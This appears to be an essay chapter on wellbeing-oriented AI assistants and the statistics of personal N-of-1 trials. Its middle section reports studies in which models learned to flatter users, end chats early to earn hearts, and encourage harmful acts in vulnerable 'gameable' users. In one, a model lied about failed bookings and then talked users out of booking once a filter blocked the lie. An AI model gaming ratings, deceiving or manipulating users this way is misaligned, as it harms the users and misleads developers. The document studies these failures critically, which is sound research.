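A user who is happy to go by the numbers still needs someone to choose which numbers. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, show how much this choice can build in. They designed a system that suggests outings only when they are likely to leave the user better off. The net benefit of an outing is

U = V − C + ε,

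where V is the value of the activity, C is the cost in time and money of getting there and back, and ε covers everything the model can't see. One version of the system makes a suggestion only if the probability that U is at least zero passes a threshold. Otherwise it keeps quiet or suggests something safer, such as a similar place nearby.

Keeping quiet when the benefit is doubtful is a good idea that more assistants could adopt. But Uğurel and Yabe also assume that a trip has no value apart from getting people to their destination. This is reasonable for a drive across town to a restaurant. Under the same assumption, though, an evening walk that ends at the user's own front door would count entirely as a drawback, unless someone had listed walking as an activity.

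Wellbeing questionnaires build in assumptions too. Anderson and colleagues suggest evaluating assistants with established instruments such as the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The first measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, which comes close to an objective list of goods. On the second, people rate their satisfaction with their lives by their own standards. Someone who spent the winter alone finishing a bleak novel might score high on the second but low on parts of the first.

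Benjamin and colleagues found that a measure's wording affects how well it matches people's choices. In 11% of cases in Denver, people would not choose the option they expected to make them more satisfied with life. The figure was 17% for each of two questions about happiness. Kahneman, who had done much to promote measuring happiness from moment to moment, came to think that people care more about life satisfaction, and UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes him as having given up on happiness.

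These are reasons to let the user see the list of possible outcomes and choose from it. The assistant should still measure outcomes, because if it measures nothing, it will go on learning from approval.

### An assistant that copies its user's values

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) takes deference to the user about as far as it can go. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has published blinded experiments on himself, proposes that each person have a language model trained to emulate her personality, values and preferences, so that it can do more of what she would do, and do it better. He complains that RLHF doesn't learn any actual person's preferences. In one study he cites, people disagreed about the quality of simple summaries up to 35% of the time, and the researchers took this as a reason to use a language model as the judge.

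Gwern's proposed guardian angel would train continually on its user's emails, notes and corrections. When unsure, it would ask her and train on the answer so it never had to ask again. Over time it would ask only a few hard questions a day. Gwern wants it to avoid wasting her time, whereas most companies try to increase engagement. He also insists that it must not guide her in any way that doesn't come from her, and that she should have "freedom from optimization pressure" when using it.

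Only the user can judge whether the assistant works, so Gwern would track measures such as how often she endorses its output and how heavily she edits its drafts. These follow a single person over time, as in an N-of-1 trial, but they show whether the assistant did what she would have done, not whether this was good for her. For example, if she underestimates how much she would enjoy a walk, an assistant that copies her perfectly will underestimate it too.

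Gwern doesn't want the copy to keep people as they are, and says a guardian angel should help its user develop her ideals and character. This seems to conflict with emulating her. People's ideas of who they want to become are often vague and change as they get older, so a model of who she is today can guide her only so far. Gwern leaves most of this work to the user, who would spend her time deciding what is worth doing. The proposal doesn't rule out a trial of evening walks, if she is the sort of person who would want one. It is still only a proposal, and he expects a serious version to cost more than $1,000 a month.

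In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right thing to copy. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often only when they need to make a decision. A user might want to walk tonight because she cares about her health and has promised a neighbour she would. If the neighbour moves away, a system that had learned only that she wanted to walk would keep suggesting it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. A good human assistant doesn't try to maximise her employer's preferences, and she sometimes tells him things he would rather not hear.

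### The charge of paternalism

One objection to the opt-in wellbeing mode that Anderson and colleagues propose is that training on immediate preferences is the right default, because it produces assistants that most people find pleasant and useful. On this view, an assistant that pursued long-term wellbeing could seem intrusive or moralising, and people would stop using it. Anderson and colleagues reply that the default can stay as it is, as long as people who want the other mode can have it.

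The second objection is that any target for wellbeing imposes contested values, and that an assistant's disagreement can become coercive. They answer that the user can overrule the assistant or switch the mode off. They admit that some paternalism would remain, because defaults, labels and wording also steer people. They want someone to audit these as well.

Opting in deals fairly well with coercion but less well with contested values. A user who switches on a "wellbeing mode" has agreed to be challenged, but the company may still have chosen the scale used to decide when to challenge her. Letting her also choose the outcome being measured would answer more of the objection.

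Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a diligent parent who doesn't give in to every request for candy. Infante and colleagues use almost the same example to make a different point. They argue that a two-year-old who wants more chocolate isn't making a mistake, because the chocolate really is delicious and she can't yet grasp the reasons against it. Her parent overrules her for her own good, which few adults would accept from software. Anderson and colleagues also compare the assistant to a therapist and a mentor. These comparisons fit better, since an adult chooses these people partly because they will disagree with her, and she can leave.

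### A father's evenings

Suppose a father has a three-year-old daughter, and his assistant helps him run a trial set up like the one of evening walks. In four of the eight weeks he does dinner, bath and bedtime, and in the rest his partner does them while he has the evening to himself. His nightly ratings average 5.9 in the childcare weeks and 6.6 in the others. Suppose also that this difference is not just noise.

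An assistant built only to raise his ratings would tell him that he is happier when his partner does bedtime, and offer to ask her to do it more often. Most supporters of testing would want a more careful approach. Because he gives his rating at nine o'clock, shortly after the argument about pyjamas, they might add a question on Sundays about how close he feels to his daughter. They might also test parts of the evening separately. If the ratings are low because dinner is late and everyone is hungry, he could solve the problem without giving up any bedtimes.

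Those who would leave the judgement to him think the assistant should say something like: "Your ratings were about 0.7 points lower in the weeks you did bedtime. You've told me these evenings matter to you. Would you like to change anything?" In their view, it should not recommend fewer evenings based on the ratings alone. It also should not withhold the result to spare his feelings, because that too would be deciding for him.

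Gwern's guardian angel would probably predict that he wants to keep doing bedtime, and turn down late meetings so that he can. That is what he would want if he does it out of love, but if he does it mainly out of guilt, the copy would reproduce the guilt unless one of its questions made him think about it.

Bernheim and Rangel's method would compare his choices under different conditions. It would rank bedtime above a free evening if he chose bedtime both at breakfast and at half past six after a bad day. If he chose it at breakfast but tried to get out of it at half past six, the method would rank neither above the other. Discarding the evening choices because he was tired would rank bedtime higher, but his tiredness may be a good reason to take a night off.

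His reasons for the preference also matter. He may think that putting his daughter to bed is part of being her father, and a low rating would show that he feels worse for doing it, not that his reason is wrong. The arrangement also affects his daughter and his partner, and the trial measured neither of them. Four weeks of extra bedtimes may have lowered his partner's wellbeing by as much as they raised his.

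### Results as advice

Both sides could accept a trial whose results inform his judgement without replacing it. Before it starts, he would choose the outcomes and write down what result would make him reconsider. Choosing the outcomes in advance stops him or the assistant from later picking whichever measure gives the most welcome answer. Afterwards the assistant would report the difference, how uncertain it is, and what the trial didn't measure. It would leave his calendar alone until he had decided, and he could still overrule the result.

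Some people will ignore every result they dislike, which supporters of testing might complain about, but they will at least know what they are turning down. The many small decisions that a person never looks at are a harder problem. An assistant has to list its suggestions in some order, just as a cafeteria manager has to put some food at the front. It could use the person's trial results to choose the order if they agreed to this beforehand and could easily change it.

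The father might well keep every bedtime, move dinner half an hour earlier, and ask the assistant to find out whether that helps.

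## The case that an experimenting assistant would learn to manipulate

The father's assistant could easily make earlier dinners look like a success. In the weeks with early dinners, it could remark on how calm the evening sounded just before asking for his rating. He might then give a 7 instead of a 6, and the extra point would count as an effect of the dinners. An assistant that runs trials also talks to the user every day and asks for the ratings, so it can influence them without changing much else.

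Manipulation here means influence on a person's beliefs, wants or standards that bypasses her judgement, or that she would reject if she understood it. The argument that an experimenting assistant would learn to manipulate people assumes only that it keeps doing whatever raises the ratings, not that it intends to manipulate anyone.

### Ways to raise a rating

Suppose a user's rating on a given day is the sum of two parts,

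R = W + B,

where W is how well the day went for her, on the same 0-to-10 scale, and B is everything else that moves the number, such as her standards or her wish to be polite. The effect of an option on her ratings is its effect on W plus its effect on B. Choosing the weeks at random keeps the weather and quarrels at work from distorting the estimate of this total. It can't separate the two parts, because an option that changes B really does cause higher ratings.

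An assistant can raise W by suggesting something that helps. It can raise B by promising great results, so that she looks out for them, or by telling her that an ordinary day is about a 7, so that she applies a lower standard. It can also mention how much work has gone into her plan, which makes a low rating feel ungrateful. (If the promise really does make her feel better, that part of the effect belongs in W.)

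The assistant could also create a need and then meet it. Suppose her ratings normally average 6.5, and the assistant sends her long, reassuring messages every evening in alternate weeks. She comes to rely on them, so her average stays at 6.5 in the weeks with messages but falls to 5.9 in the weeks without. The trial would show a benefit of 0.6 points, although the messages have only made her worse off. Coffee can have a similar effect on regular drinkers, who feel bad on the days they skip it. A week or two of ratings before the first message would expose the problem, but the minimum design of four periods doesn't include them.

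Switching repeatedly between conditions gives some protection against lasting influence. If the assistant persuades a user in week 1 to lower her standards and she keeps them low, her ratings rise in all later weeks under every condition, so the difference between conditions hardly changes. A trial therefore mostly rewards influence that comes and goes with the condition, such as a compliment just before the rating. An assistant that tried to raise her average rating over the whole year would be rewarded for lasting influence too.

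### A perfect trial that selects the wrong option

Suppose option X is the evening walk, and it raises both her wellbeing and her ratings by 0.3 points. Option Y is an evening chat in which the assistant goes over her day, praises how she handled it and then asks for the rating. Suppose Y raises her ratings by 0.6 points but has no effect on her wellbeing.

| Option | Effect on wellbeing (W) | Effect on reporting (B) | Effect on ratings (R) |
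|---|---|---|---|
| X: walk | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Y: chat | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A perfect trial, with no noise, no carryover and no missing days, would find effects of exactly 0.3 for the walks and 0.6 for the chat. The assistant would recommend the chat, and she would miss the 0.3 points a day that the walks would have given her.

More data would make the assistant less likely to choose X, the better option for her. If the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is 0.4 points, X comes out ahead by chance about 23% of the time. With ten times as much data, that falls to about 1%. Partial pooling wouldn't help either if the chat has the same effect on other people, because their data would also favour Y. The assistant would need evidence other than the ratings to prefer X.

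Something like this happened in a large experiment at Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. They then randomly assigned users to the original or to one of two new versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them than the original, a difference far too large to be chance. But its helpfulness score, given by a separate model trained on experts' ratings, fell by 16%. It also said "bye" about four times as often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations, sometimes before the user had finished.

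The experiment compared groups of users, but randomisation served the same purpose as it would within one person. The experiment correctly showed that the new version caused more hearts. Han and colleagues preferred a milder version, with 9.7% more hearts and a 4% loss of helpfulness. They could make that choice only because they had measured something other than hearts.

OpenAI made the opposite choice in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, alongside other changes. Users in a small randomised test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days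 after the release. The company thinks the user ratings probably contributed to this behaviour, in combination with the other changes.

### Whose preferences should count

In the X and Y example, the rating doesn't reflect the user's actual wellbeing. The problem is harder when the assistant changes what she wants, because she is then sincerely satisfied by her new standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turns out to satisfy her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling content with it, which would have horrified her at the start.

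Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. In the ordinary version, the system takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The system tries to maximise the total score. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as s. The same step can then get different scores under different reward functions, so somebody has to decide which one to use.

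One of their examples is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would score being shown one at −100, but once he believes in them, he scores it at +100. If the system goes by Bob's judgement at each step, the first conspiracy video lowers its total by 100 points, the second cancels that loss, and from the third onwards the system scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone. Nothing the system can do is best by both Bob's old standards and his new ones. The same scores could describe a man who hates running until somebody talks him into it, so they aren't enough to determine which Bob is right.

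Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as she is at that step | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person as she was at the start | She can't legitimately change her mind |
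| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but her development must stay as it would have been | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| Privileged | One version of her that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick that version |
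| ParetoUD | Every version she could become must find it at least as good as doing nothing | A single dissenting version can block everything |

The trial of evening walks uses something close to the first objective, since each night's rating reflects the user's preferences that night. If the assistant went by her initial preferences instead, it would gain nothing by changing her standards. But a therapy chatbot with this objective would keep encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought if he endorsed them at the start, even if he would later have questioned them. The objective can also cause changes that nobody wants. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

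Judging an assistant by the user's final preferences takes advantage of her hindsight, but the assistant may have changed those preferences. Carroll and colleagues regard ordinary RLHF as close to this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Anderson and colleagues' proposal to reward advice that leads to less regret seems to have the same weakness, since a user may have few regrets either because she chose well or because the assistant talked her out of them.

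After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with clickbait, which pleases people at once but loses their trust later. But a system that plans further ahead can also gain more reward by influencing people slowly. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't go back after switching. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead.

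These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The model also requires a "do nothing" baseline, which is hard to define for an assistant that someone uses all day. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved the problem.

### Training on simulated users

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people for approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, collected new conversations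 and repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a simulated user in a therapy-style chat wanted to take drugs or steal and would reward encouragement, the model learned to give it. It also learned to say that failed bookings had gone through, to play down the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

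In these experiments every user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore had only 2% of the therapy users reward them, and gave these "gameable" users descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

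This result is troubling for an assistant that adapts to one person at a time. A company that looked at all its users together would see good advice in 98% of conversations, and a trial with one user from the other 2% would correctly show that the assistant's approach raised her ratings. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. An assistant's stated concern for wellbeing is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good. The two safeguards the researchers tried only partly worked. For example, when a filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, the model talked users out of booking instead.

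The study had no real users, and the researchers wrote some of its simulated users to be gameable. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, was too unstable to show whether it would make the behaviour worse. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar behaviour after the same kind of training.

Results from real users since then have been milder. The Meta chatbot's premature goodbyes and GPT-4o's flattery both exploited approval, but neither is nearly as harmful as encouraging theft. The largest later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared at that level in fewer than one conversation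 in a thousand.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs up more often than average. Some of these users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and their ratings were also above average. Users who had acted against their values gave ratings well below average and often showed signs of regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had drafted. People seem to give lower ratings once they notice they have been influenced, so a rating given weeks later might reveal some manipulation, but probably not the kind that leaves the user believing something false.

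The data are observational, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated other replies. Sharma and colleagues also had a model write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt it into taking over the user's judgement, then used a standard preference model, of the kind developers use in training, to pick the best answer to each. This hardly changed the share of harmful answers. Training on approval therefore apparently doesn't always push towards manipulation, at least when the developers also train the preference model to value honesty and harmlessness.

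### Advice that changes people for the better

One reply to the argument is that good advice changes people too. A therapist may spend months getting a perfectionist to lower her standards. If the patient's ratings rise from 5 to 7 because she has stopped blaming herself for small mistakes, few people would say that the therapist had gamed the score. A friend who persuades someone to take up walking also changes what that person expects from an evening. An assistant that avoided all such effects would be a poor adviser, and the table shows how little it could do under the constrained objective.

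*Moral Change or Noise?* separates legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones by how they came about. It proposes that an AI system follow a change that came from the person's own deliberation, and perhaps ignore one that didn't. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't count a change in behaviour as harmful if the user's beliefs remain accurate and her actions fit her values. Both approaches need evidence about how the change happened, which a rating doesn't contain.

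An assistant could supply some of this evidence by explaining what it is doing. It might say, "I'd like to try something that works by getting you to judge your days less harshly." If she agrees, and still endorses the change a month later, the intervention is hard to call manipulation. Option Y would probably fail this test, because most people who learned that the praise was meant to raise the number would discount it or ask the assistant to stop.

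*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the amount of influence instead, which it calls "bounded influence". A designer would estimate how a person's preferences would have developed under some baseline, then cap how far and how quickly the system may move those preferences away from that path. This would restrain an assistant that was gradually lowering someone's standards, but it would also slow the perfectionist's recovery.

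### A short menu and a slow trial

The other main reply is that the assistant can try only what the user has approved. Suppose that before the trial she approves an evening walk, an earlier bedtime, and no phone after nine. She hasn't approved the praise-filled chat, so the assistant never tries it or discovers that it raises her ratings. In open-ended optimisation, by contrast, the assistant varies the wording, timing and tone of everything it sends and keeps whatever raises the ratings.

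Theoretical work supports this distinction up to a point. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute score unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. They prove that when a system can behave in any way, including at random, an imperfect substitute is unhackable only if one of the two scores never varies. Three habits, though, might well rank in the same order by her ratings as by her wellbeing. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that removing options can never increase the largest gap between the substitute score and the true one, since any gap that remains was there before.

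A short list can still contain a bad option. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, whose true quality averages 0.31 at the start. When the scoring error favoured rare outputs, a method with limited freedom raised true quality to 0.60, while picking the top scorer from thousands of samples lowered it to about 0.10. But when the error favoured the most common output, the limited method lowered true quality to 0.04. If the user's list included "talk to the assistant before bed", the assistant could choose option Y from the first day.

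The assistant's manner can also change along with an approved option. If the assistant is warmer in the walking weeks, the trial measures the combined effect of walks and warmth, and the user has approved only the walks. She or the developer could prevent this by fixing the wording of the nightly question and the reminders before the trial starts.

Slow trials help because they give the assistant few chances to learn what sways her. An eight-week trial produces one comparison, so a year has room for about six. An assistant that adjusted ten messages a day in response to her reactions would make 3,650 adjustments in a year. Experience with commercial chatbots also suggests that less optimisation does less damage. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model optimised for engagement. For version 12, the reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies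 above the old ones 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers then decided to keep that figure below 65%, and engagement grew again in later versions. The cap made the score a better guide to engagement, though engagement is still quite different from wellbeing.

A fixed trial can also turn into open-ended optimisation without anyone deciding that it should. Konigorski and colleagues would allow a fixed or an adaptive schedule, and suggest contextual bandits, algorithms that keep trying options but increasingly favour whatever has worked in similar situations. An adaptive schedule is probably harmless when the trial compares three habits, and it would spare the user some weeks of an option that isn't helping. It is riskier when the options are ways of talking to her, because an assistant can keep generating new ones.

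The same thing can happen across users. If a company ran a million short trials and trained its next assistant to suggest whatever had won, it would be searching for the options that raise ratings most, even though each user had tried only three. Some of the winners would be like option Y. A user could protect herself by writing her own list of options, but she would then miss suggestions she'd never have thought of.

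## Can one person's data show an effect? Noise, trends and carryover

A slow trial of three habits gives an assistant few chances to learn what sways its user, but it also produces few ratings. Ratings go up and down for many reasons, so a month of them may not show whether evening walks made a difference. Carryover can also distort the comparison between weeks with and without walks.

### Ordinary variation that looks personal

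The statistician Stephen Senn (2018) argues in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* that researchers often mistake ordinary variation for a personal response. In one trial he describes, 71 patients took the same drug at two different doses. Twenty improved enough to count as "responders" on both doses, 29 on neither, and 14 on the higher dose only. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which is hard to explain if responding is a fixed trait. They were probably just better on one occasion than on the other. If the trial had compared two different drugs, Senn adds, researchers might have concluded that one drug suited those eight people.

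Sorting results into successes and failures makes the mistake easier to make. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* points out that a trivial effect of an Alzheimer's drug can push people who were just short of the cutoff over it. An assistant that counted "good days", such as those rated 7 or higher, would have the same problem. If the user rates many days close to 7, a tiny improvement could add a lot of good days.

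The remedy is to repeat the comparison. The differences among several walking weeks show how much a user's ratings vary when the condition stays the same, and an effect of walking has to be distinguishable from that variation. Senn therefore wants more N-of-1 trials, but he expects them to show that people respond differently to treatments less often than enthusiasts for personalised medicine assume.

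Ordinary group trials provide some evidence that people respond similarly to the same treatment. If a drug helped some patients a lot and others not at all, treated patients' outcomes would normally be more spread out than those of untreated patients. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* found that in most trials the spread hardly changed or even shrank. This doesn't prove that everyone benefits equally, because a drug that helps the worst-off patients most can narrow the spread even if its effects vary widely. These trials also tested medicines, and people may well differ more in which leisure activities suit them.

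### How small an effect a month can show

Suppose a user's daily ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This seems a reasonable figure, since the researchers who planned *combined N-of-1 trials to assess open-label placebo treatment for antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* assumed the same for daily ratings on an 11-point scale. She walks on 15 days and doesn't on another 15. If each day's ups and downs are independent of the day before, the standard error of the difference, which is how far the estimate will typically be from the truth, is

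1.5 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.55 points.

By convention, an estimate is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of producing a significant estimate, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. This is about 1.5 points on a happiness scale from 0 to 10, and few habits are likely to have an effect that large.

An effect of 0.3 points would be more plausible. The number of days she would need under each condition is

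n = 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.3)² ≈ 390,

so the trial would last more than two years. The eight-week trial has 28 days per condition, which gives a standard error of 0.40 and a detectable effect of about 1.1 points.

A significant result from a short trial can also mislead. If the true effect is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.55, only about one trial in twelve will give a significant result. Every such result will overstate the size of the effect more than threefold, and about one in fourteen will point in the wrong direction.

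Still, 80% power may be too strict a requirement. A user choosing between two harmless ways to spend an evening can choose whichever had the better average. With a true effect of 0.3 points, she would choose correctly 71% of the time after a month and 77% of the time after eight weeks, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Medical researchers make similar compromises. The protocol *Efficacy of ultra-micronized palmitoylethanolamide (um-PEA) in geriatric patients with chronic pain* gives each patient only two pairs of periods, and states that single trials short enough to be practical rarely reach 80% power. The researchers thought two pairs were enough because they already had some confidence in the supplement.

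Companies will want faster answers because many users lose interest within a week. *Progressive Bayesian Confidence Architectures for Cold-Start Personal Health Analytics* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a system that reports a "clue" once the probability that a habit helps, or the probability that it harms, passes 70%. This took about five days in simulated data, but the simulated effects were large, at 1.8 to 2.5 points, compared with daily noise of only 1.2. If a habit does nothing and the system starts with almost no prior information, the calculated probability that the habit helps is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance of a false clue on any given day is roughly 60%. Chakraborty tells users that clues are preliminary, which helps, but a user who reads that coffee may be making her anxious will probably start to watch for signs of anxiety.

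The system also gives less weight to surprising findings, such as exercise lowering someone's mood. This will often be right, since most such findings are flukes. But a user who really does feel worse after exercise is one of the people a personal trial could help most.

### Days that resemble their neighbours

A bad Tuesday often follows a bad Monday, because a cold or a quarrel can last more than a day. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and the calculations so far assume there is none. *Analysis of N-of-1 trials using Bayesian distributed lag model with autocorrelated errors* (Liao, Qian and colleagues, 2021) estimated it for two cancer survivors who rated their depression from 0 to 10 every day for 12 weeks. The correlation between one day's unexplained variation and the next day's was about 0.5 for one patient and 0.4 for the other.

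How much this matters depends on the schedule. The table gives the standard error for 30 days of ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Schedule | Independent days | Autocorrelation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days with walks, then 15 without | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 15 of each in random order | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Strict alternation, day by day | 0.55 | 0.32 |

A bad patch of four or five days falls entirely into one condition when the conditions come in long blocks, but if they alternate daily, each gets about half of it and most of its effect on the comparison cancels. Weekly switches behave more like long blocks. In the eight-week trial of evening walks, an autocorrelation of 0.5 would raise the standard error from 0.40 to about 0.60.

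An analyst who ignores autocorrelation won't notice any of this, because the usual formula still gives 0.55 for the 15-day blocks. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time would then do so more than 20% of the time. Tang and Landes (2020), in *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation*, developed corrected tests. If successive differences are uncorrelated, 12 pairs of periods give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.77 standard deviations (of the differences within pairs). If the correlation is 0.4, the effect has to be 1.25 standard deviations for the same chance. With four pairs, it has to be 1.65 without correlation and 4.08 with a correlation of 0.4. Most published trials are small. In one review that Tang and Landes cite, the median number of switches was three, and 44% of the trials used ordinary t-tests.

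The order walk-none-none-walk cancels out a steady upward or downward trend in mood, but not a curved one. Suppose a friend comes to stay for the middle two weeks and raises the user's mood by 0.4 points. The user doesn't walk in either week, so walking appears to lower her mood by 0.4 points. Choosing the order at random can't prevent such coincidences, but it makes them as likely to make walking look better as to make it look worse.

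Researchers disagree about how well randomisation protects against autocorrelation and carryover. According to *Person as Population* (2019), it eliminates the confounding they would otherwise cause. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, note that other researchers think these problems still need attention in a randomised trial. Both views seem partly right. The errors would average out if the assistant could rerun the same two months with every possible treatment order. But the user lives through only one order, and the standard error of the resulting estimate still depends on how her days are related.

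Piccininni and colleagues show that subtracting one condition's average from the other's works if each day's outcome depends only on that day's condition, fixed facts about the person, and noise unrelated to other days. With trends or lasting effects, an analyst has to model how each day depends on the days before it and calculate what would have happened under each schedule. The user can't check most of the assumptions this requires, so the assistant should at least tell her whether a different model would have changed its advice.

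### How much weight one person's result deserves

Partial pooling helps with noise. If personal effects vary around a known average with a standard deviation of τ, her own result gets the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Suppose τ is 0.3 points. With 15 days per condition, SE² is 0.30, so w is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.30), or about 0.23. She would need 50 days per condition for her own result to get half the weight.

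*The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles* (Senn, 2024) shows how much pooling can narrow the range of patients' results. It uses simulated data from 12 asthma patients, most of whom tried each of two treatments three times. The patients' own results range from a gain of 50 ml to a gain of 348 ml in the air they can force out in one second. But repeated comparisons in the same patient vary so much that there is little evidence of real differences between patients. Pooling therefore gives a patient's own result a weight of about 0.14 and the group average the rest, which shrinks the range to roughly 174 to 216 ml. Patients whose raw results look very different may in fact respond similarly.

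Other people's data can also help estimate how noisy a patient's ratings are. Three pairs of periods from one patient give only a very rough estimate of this noise, and the confidence interval has to be more than twice as wide to allow for that uncertainty. Senn suggests estimating the noise from similar patients, even when an analyst wants to estimate the effect from the patient's own data alone.

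All this makes personalisation less valuable than it sounds. Suppose the average effect of walks is 0.2 points and τ is 0.3. An assistant that recommends walks to everyone gains its users 0.2 points a day on average. If each user first does the 30-day trial and the assistant recommends walks only to those whose pooled estimate is above zero, the average gain rises to about 0.205, a small improvement for a month of effort. Even perfect knowledge of everyone's personal effect would raise it only to about 0.245.

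The trial is more useful when other people's results leave it unclear whether the habit will help the user. If the average effect is zero and τ is still 0.3, the same trial gains about 0.06 points a day. If the average is 0.2 but τ is 1.0, the user's own result gets a weight of 0.77 and the trial gains about 0.26 points. An assistant should therefore save its trials for habits that help some people and harm others, perhaps afternoon naps, and recommend the ones that help nearly everyone a little. But estimating τ takes repeated trials in many people, so a company would have to run many trials from which users learned little before it knew which ones were worth running.

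### Letting early results change the schedule

A fixed schedule keeps the user on the worse option for half of the trial. Bandit algorithms are designed to avoid this. Thompson sampling, a common version, has the assistant choose each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. If walks look 80% likely to be better, the user walks on about 80% of days.

The algorithm helps most when the options differ a lot. If the effect is 1.5 points, it could spare her many bad evenings within the first month. If the effect is 0.3 points, an even split lowers her average daily score by only 0.15 points compared with always using the better option, and the algorithm learns too slowly to recover much of that.

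But this makes her estimate less precise. If the assistant ends up with 25 days with walks and 5 without, the standard error is 0.73 points instead of 0.55. The estimate also tends to be too low for an option that starts badly. After two unlucky days at the beginning, the assistant rarely tries that option again, so there are few later days to offset them in its average.

Trends do more damage. Suppose walks have no effect, but the user's mood falls by 0.2 points a week over eight weeks of autumn. In the first four weeks, she walks on half of the days. Her mood happens to be better on some of those days, so the algorithm then schedules walks on six days out of seven. Most of her walks therefore fall in the last four weeks, when her mood is lower, and they appear to have lowered it by about 0.3 points. The assistant can correct for this by recording the probability of each day's choice and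 giving more weight to ratings from days when the choice was unlikely, though this adds noise. It could also keep every probability between, say, 20% and 80%, so that neither option goes untried for long.

Daza explains that researchers who study treatments that adapt to the patient usually want to know how well the whole set of rules for adapting them works, not what one treatment does each time. He describes a compromise in which a person completes an ordinary trial, decides which options to keep, drop or add, and then starts another trial. For an assistant comparing a few evening habits, this seems better than a bandit because the user gets a clear result after each trial and makes the decision herself.

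### Effects that last into the next day

The table of standard errors suggests that the user should alternate every day. But fast switching works badly when effects last. Suppose her rating on day t is

Yₜ = b₀ + b₁Aₜ + b₂Aₜ₋₁ + noise,

where Aₜ is 1 if she walks that day and 0 if she doesn't. A walk adds b₁ = 1.0 point on the day itself and b₂ = 0.5 points on the next day, perhaps because she sleeps better. What the assistant measures depends on the schedule.

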